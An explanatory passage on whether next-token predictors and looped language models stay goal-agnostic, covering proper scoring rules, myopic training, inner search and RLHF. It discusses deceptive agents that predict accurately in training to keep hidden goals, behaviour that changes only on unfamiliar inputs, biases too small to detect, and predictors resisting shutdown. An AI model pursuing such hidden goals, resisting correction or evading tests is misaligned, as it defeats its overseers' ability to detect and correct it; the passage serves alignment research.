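Such a model can still play a character with goals. Given the start of a chess game between strong players, it predicts strong moves. Given a game of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces, it predicts moves that give pieces away. If a preference for winning at chess affected its antichess predictions, those predictions would get worse and training would weaken the preference. Proponents argue that the more varied the training text, the fewer such preferences could survive training. But they regard a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons, because someone could prompt it to play a dangerous character.

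The essay *Using predictors in corrigible systems* applies the idea to corrigibility, a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down. An ideal predictor has no reason to resist shutdown, because being switched off later does not affect the accuracy of its current prediction. To prevent a shutdown through its output, it would have to distort some of its probabilities.

### The scoring rule

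The case for goal agnosticism begins with the loss. Suppose that at some point in a text, the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its expected loss is

loss(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "yes" | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6931 |
| 0.70 | 0.6109 |
| 0.71 | 0.6111 |
| 0.80 | 0.6390 |
| 0.90 | 0.7645 |

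The loss is lowest when q is 0.7. A scoring rule is proper if its loss is lowest when q equals the true probability, whatever that probability is. If the model raised q to 0.8 because "yes" would serve a goal it had, its loss would rise by 0.028, and gradient descent would push q back down. Proponents conclude that a predictor's own goals would show up as biased predictions.

The formula contains q but not the number of steps the model took to compute it, so an ordinary transformer and a looped model with a million loops both do best by answering 0.7. Proponents therefore expect a recurrent network trained on prediction to be goal-agnostic too. When they compare architectures, though, they also assume that the network has only the input text and carries no internal state from one run to the next. Classic recurrent networks and looped models whose loops share a cache violate this assumption.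 The scoring argument can hold without the assumption as long as training scores every prediction that the carried state affects. But if the software resets the state during training and lets it build up in use, the model will reach states in which training never scored its predictions.

They also worry about designs with too much room between input and output. In one fanciful example, the network passes each prediction to a simulated world, where a hero spends years on a quest to bring back the answer. The answer may be accurate, but the simulated world has room for many kinds of goals. In a network with little spare room, training tends to remove anything that does not help with prediction. Extra loops add room, though far less than a simulated world would.

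### What accurate prediction leaves open

The loss is measured only on the training text. Proponents expect that nothing would direct a predictor's errors on unfamiliar inputs toward a goal. This is plausible for most inputs, but less so when the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose depositors read a model's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is 5%, they leave their money in and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it is 95%, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 95% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate and have the same expected loss, so the scoring rule doesn't favour either one.

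*Using predictors in corrigible systems* discusses whether limited computation could rule out dangerous behaviour when the response to a forecast affects whether the forecast is correct. A forecaster may have to revise its answer many times before the forecast and the response agree, and a fixed number of steps may not be enough. A looped model can make more revisions when its loop cap is higher, so raising the cap weakens any such protection.

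Small biases are also hard to remove or detect. The penalty for raising q from 0.70 to 0.71 is only 0.00024, less than a hundredth of the penalty for raising it to 0.80, because the penalty grows roughly with the square of the bias. A tester would need about 8,400 comparable cases to detect this one-percentage-point bias at two standard errors. A bias a tenth as large would require about 840,000 cases, and one that appeared only in rare contexts could be undetectable in the average.

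The essay proposes a more general test, in which the tester cuts existing texts in half, has the model rewrite each second half, and scores the originals and the rewritten versions with a reward function. A consistent difference suggests that the model favours that reward. One candidate is how easy the text is to predict, since a model optimising for the success of its later predictions might steer towards repetitive text. Testers can't try every possible reward, though, and the essay gives no threshold for a suspicious difference. Ordinary errors can also build up over a long continuation and look like a preference.

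The tester could instead generate many continuations from one suspicious point, or train a second network to recognise goal-directed bias in the probabilities. None of these methods depends on the architecture. For a looped model, the tester would have to repeat them at every loop count and cache setting the operator might use. The essay reports no results. Its author expected to find nothing in small predictors but thought a positive result would be an important warning.

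A model could pass all these tests and still have goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several kinds of system that could predict text well. One models the world and reports what comes next. Another is a deceptive agent that predicts accurately during training so that training will not change its real goal. Their outputs can be identical, so the loss cannot distinguish them.

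### Short-sighted training

An agent of that kind has to care about the future, because it gives accurate answers now for the sake of something later. Researchers therefore ask whether training is myopic, or short-sighted. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three meanings: a model may not think about the future, may not value its later predictions, or may learn from data that its own outputs did not affect. The post concludes that standard language-model training is myopic only in the last sense, which it calls "consequence-blind".

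In pretraining, the next input is always the real next word, whatever the model predicted. Suppose that in the earlier example, the text after "yes" is easy to predict, with a loss of 0.1, and the text after "no" is hard, with a loss of 2. The later loss averages 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.67 for any value of q, so the best q is still 0.7.

Now suppose the model picks the word itself, choosing "yes" with probability q, and training also scores it on the text that follows its choice. The expected total loss becomes

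−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q) + 0.1q + 2(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is about 0.89. Training would now favour steering towards easy text at the expense of accuracy.

Ordinary gradient descent could not discover this, because sampling a word blocks the gradient of the later loss. Reinforcement learning avoids that problem by estimating the effect from many samples.

Hidden states can serve later predictions even in an ordinary transformer. Through attention, the loss on a later token affects what the network learns to compute at earlier ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured this effect by training models while blocking the gradients from later losses to earlier positions. It tested for pre-caching, in which a model computes features that are not needed for the current prediction but are useful for a later one. In the alternative, called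 breadcrumbs, the features most useful for the current token also happen to help later ones. The paper found clear pre-caching on an artificial task. Its results on ordinary text fitted breadcrumbs better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

Pre-caching may make the current prediction slightly worse, but *Using predictors in corrigible systems* reports no sign that it has given transformers a goal-directed bias. Looping within one token changes little, because all the loops process the same fixed text to produce one prediction, and that prediction is not fed back as input during training. Early loops learn to compute what later loops will use, though, much as lower layers do for higher ones.

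Training through hidden steps removes this separation. Coconut trains a hidden step only through its effect on later text. In the full-bandwidth transformer, the same top-layer state produces the current prediction and feeds the next step. Training can therefore make the current prediction slightly worse if the resulting state improves later ones.

| Training method | Top-layer state feeds the next step | Later inputs depend on the model's written output |
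|---|---|---|
| Pretraining an ordinary transformer | No | No |
| Pretraining with loops within each token | No, only the next loop | No |
| Coconut's hidden steps | Yes | No |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning on an ordinary transformer | No | Yes |

A comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* mentions stop-gradients as a way to avoid such pressure. A stop-gradient treats the earlier value as a constant, as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model does between segments. But an early step then can't learn from the later loss what information to pass on, and learning this is much of the reason for having a hidden channel.

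Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer still learned from fixed text that their outputs could not change. Training could shape their hidden states to influence the model's own later computation, but it did not reward influence on the outside world. In that sense, their training remained consequence-blind. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that this property fails when models train on AI-written text, because a model's outputs can then affect its later training data.

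### Simulated agents

A predictor without goals may still have to model people who have them. Proponents of goal agnosticism concede that prediction training would reward a network for simulating a complete deceptive agent inside one prediction, if it could, because the simulation would help predict what such an agent writes.

One of their replies is that compute per token is fixed, and a small enough step can't contain the whole agent. This reply fails for recurrent models, because extra loops can supply the missing serial steps. A recurrent model might still fail to learn such a long procedure, as the models in the star-graph task did, but its architecture would no longer rule the procedure out.

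The other reply is that a simulated agent that breaks character makes the model's predictions less accurate. Suppose the agent works out that it is in a simulation and changes its behaviour. The character in the text doesn't know this, so the prediction no longer matches the text and the loss rises. Training should therefore keep the agent in character however many computation steps the model has.

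That reply still holds for recurrent models, but only where the training data would expose the difference. An agent that stayed in character on every training text and broke character only on unfamiliar inputs would never raise the training loss. Proponents answer that the agent would need some flaw in the simulation to tell unfamiliar inputs from training texts, and that further training would repair such flaws. They admit that the repair is not guaranteed where data is sparse.

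Staying in character can also require self-awareness. If the writer of a text is a language model, an accurate prediction should reflect that. A comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports from experience, without measurements, that larger models often become aware that they are language models generating text. The accuracy argument also does not rule out a model portraying a liar when the text calls for one.

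*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a related danger, that a predictor might search through programs for one that helps solve its problem and then run a harmful one. Unlike an agent that shared human goals, a predictor would have no reason to avoid this. The paper suggests moving more of the work into written reasoning, so that the model can solve hard problems without being able to search through programs in a single pass. For this to work, the model's written reasoning must become good enough to oversee such searches before a single pass can run one. Adding loops immediately makes each pass more powerful, which leaves less time to develop that oversight.

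Proponents also argue that an ideal predictor has no goal that disguising its hidden states would serve, even when it is predicting a liar's words, so good enough tools for reading those states should reveal the deception. This argument does not assume limited computation, so it holds for any number of loops. It removes one obstacle to reading the states, but researchers still have to build the tools.

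### Pressures for and against inner search

A model can be goal-agnostic and still search, so safety depends on the objective of the search. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that every competent predictor is likely to be an inner optimizer to some degree, because it has to choose what to use its computation for. A model predicting tomorrow's posts on a web forum, for example, can't model the entire world in equal detail.

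In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to discourage inner search and a preference for short descriptions to encourage it. In their example, a list of every turn in a long maze takes many bits to store, while a program that solves any maze can be short. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce the general program even if it used only one maze. They list shared weights as one of the design choices that create this preference.

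Looped models reuse the same weights in every loop. If one step of a search takes four layers, an ordinary network that runs sixteen steps has to learn the same operation in 64 separate layers, while a looped network has to learn it only once, in four. Hubinger and colleagues also speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimizer. A looped network is compact only in its description, because its circuit is large and deep once all the loops are written out.

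Current looped language models have little to counter this pressure. Graves's ponder cost directly penalized running time, but Huginn has no such penalty, and Ouro's training rewarded varied stopping times rather than early ones. The remaining limits are the cap on loops and the cost of computation. However, sharing weights across loops doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to search. The small regression networks learned something close to gradient descent, but Huginn and Ouro stop benefiting from extra loops at about the number used in their training.

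Hubinger and colleagues argue that a time penalty makes inner search less likely, but makes any optimizer that does emerge more likely to pursue a proxy, a convenient substitute for the intended goal. Pursuing a proxy is faster because the optimizer doesn't have to work out how each action serves the real goal. They give the example of a child who cares only about passing on its genes. To see any reason not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than simply disliking pain. By the same reasoning, extra loops make inner search more likely but weaken one of the pressures towards proxies.

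The simplicity of the goal also matters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that once a model has learned to represent the world, the goal of predicting the next token adds almost nothing to its description, while the goal of satisfying human preferences would add a great deal. A preference for simple models therefore creates less pressure to replace prediction with some other goal, even if it encourages search.

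The paper acknowledges that a predictor also needs to represent how its data came from the world, for example which websites and years it came from. The paper calls this representation the model's "camera". A deceptive agent need not store that information, because it can work out during each run which answer best serves its goal. But it needs its own camera to track that goal, such as a count of paperclips. Which system is simpler depends largely on which camera is simpler, and the paper does not settle this. The agent's calculation during each run takes computation, so a tight time limit should favour the honest predictor here, but recurrence relaxes that limit.

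*Using predictors in corrigible systems* says that universal transformers with adaptive computation time are likely to learn richer forms of internal optimization. Its author considers learned optimization virtually inevitable in predictors but doubts that it would lead to harmful goals. Harmful goals that developed gradually would make predictions worse before the model knew how to hide them, so training would remove them. If they appeared suddenly, the model would need a nearly complete strategy for surviving training from the start.

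*Conditioning Predictive Models* agrees that pretraining gives a model little direct reason to plan for the long term. However, the model has to predict people who make long-term plans, so it will probably learn how to make them. Training might then lead the model to use that ability for its own planning. Harmful goals could therefore develop gradually, without training having to build a planner from nothing. This possibility weakens the essay's argument about sudden change.

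Neither work tests the question on a looped language model. The essay suggests checking whether a little reinforcement learning produces goal-directed bias more easily in a universal transformer than in a network with a fixed number of steps. This comparison would be more informative than further argument about which pressure is stronger.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, often using human ratings as the reward. In the yes-or-no example, a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" makes the best q equal to 1, whatever the true frequency. To limit such changes, developers often penalize the KL divergence from the pretrained model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best probability is

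q = 0.7e^(1/β) / (0.7e^(1/β) + 0.3)

This gives 0.86 when β is 1 and 0.997 when β is 0.2. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained probabilities as the starting point and the reward as evidence. So the trained model might still be a predictor, restricted to the kind of text that earns a high reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) conditioning hypothesis and describes it as plausible but uncertain.

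*Using predictors in corrigible systems* points out that fine-tuning made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate on a test based on MMLU. This shows that the model's probabilities no longer followed the scoring rule as closely, but it doesn't show that the model acquired a goal. The bias test also becomes harder to interpret, because developers want the rewarded model to differ from ordinary text, and a tester has to separate intended differences from unintended ones.

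Reinforcement learning also ends short-sighted training. The model generates its own text, and the reward for a whole answer affects how every token in it is trained, so training can favour an early token because of what follows. If the model passes hidden states between steps, the reward can shape those too. Training is also no longer consequence-blind, because the model's outputs determine its later inputs.

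The accuracy argument about simulated agents also loses its force, since a reward for helpful answers doesn't penalize an agent for stepping out of character. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a model that begins by predicting a helpful agent. Training could then remove everything except that agent's optimization process, because the reward no longer requires the model to predict anything else. The paper suggests mixing in further pretraining so that the model still has to predict ordinary text.

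Prediction may also lose its advantage in simplicity, because the model now has to store a description of the right kind of helpful agent. That description could be more complicated than one of an agent that has a simple goal and works out what the raters want. Time pressure could also have the opposite effect in a looped model. A penalty on long answers counts written tokens but not loops, so it would favour moving reasoning out of the text and into the hidden states.

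The essay instead proposes keeping the prediction loss and adding ratings to the training text as labels. The model learns what highly rated and poorly rated text looks like, and the user asks for the kind they want. Separate labels for friendliness and correctness would let a user request a friendly answer that is completely wrong, so the model would have to learn to distinguish friendliness from correctness. The loss is still a proper scoring rule, whether or not the model is looped. But if the model generates its own examples, its training data again depends on its outputs. The essay warns that a strange self-generated example might be the only training data for an entire region of possible inputs.
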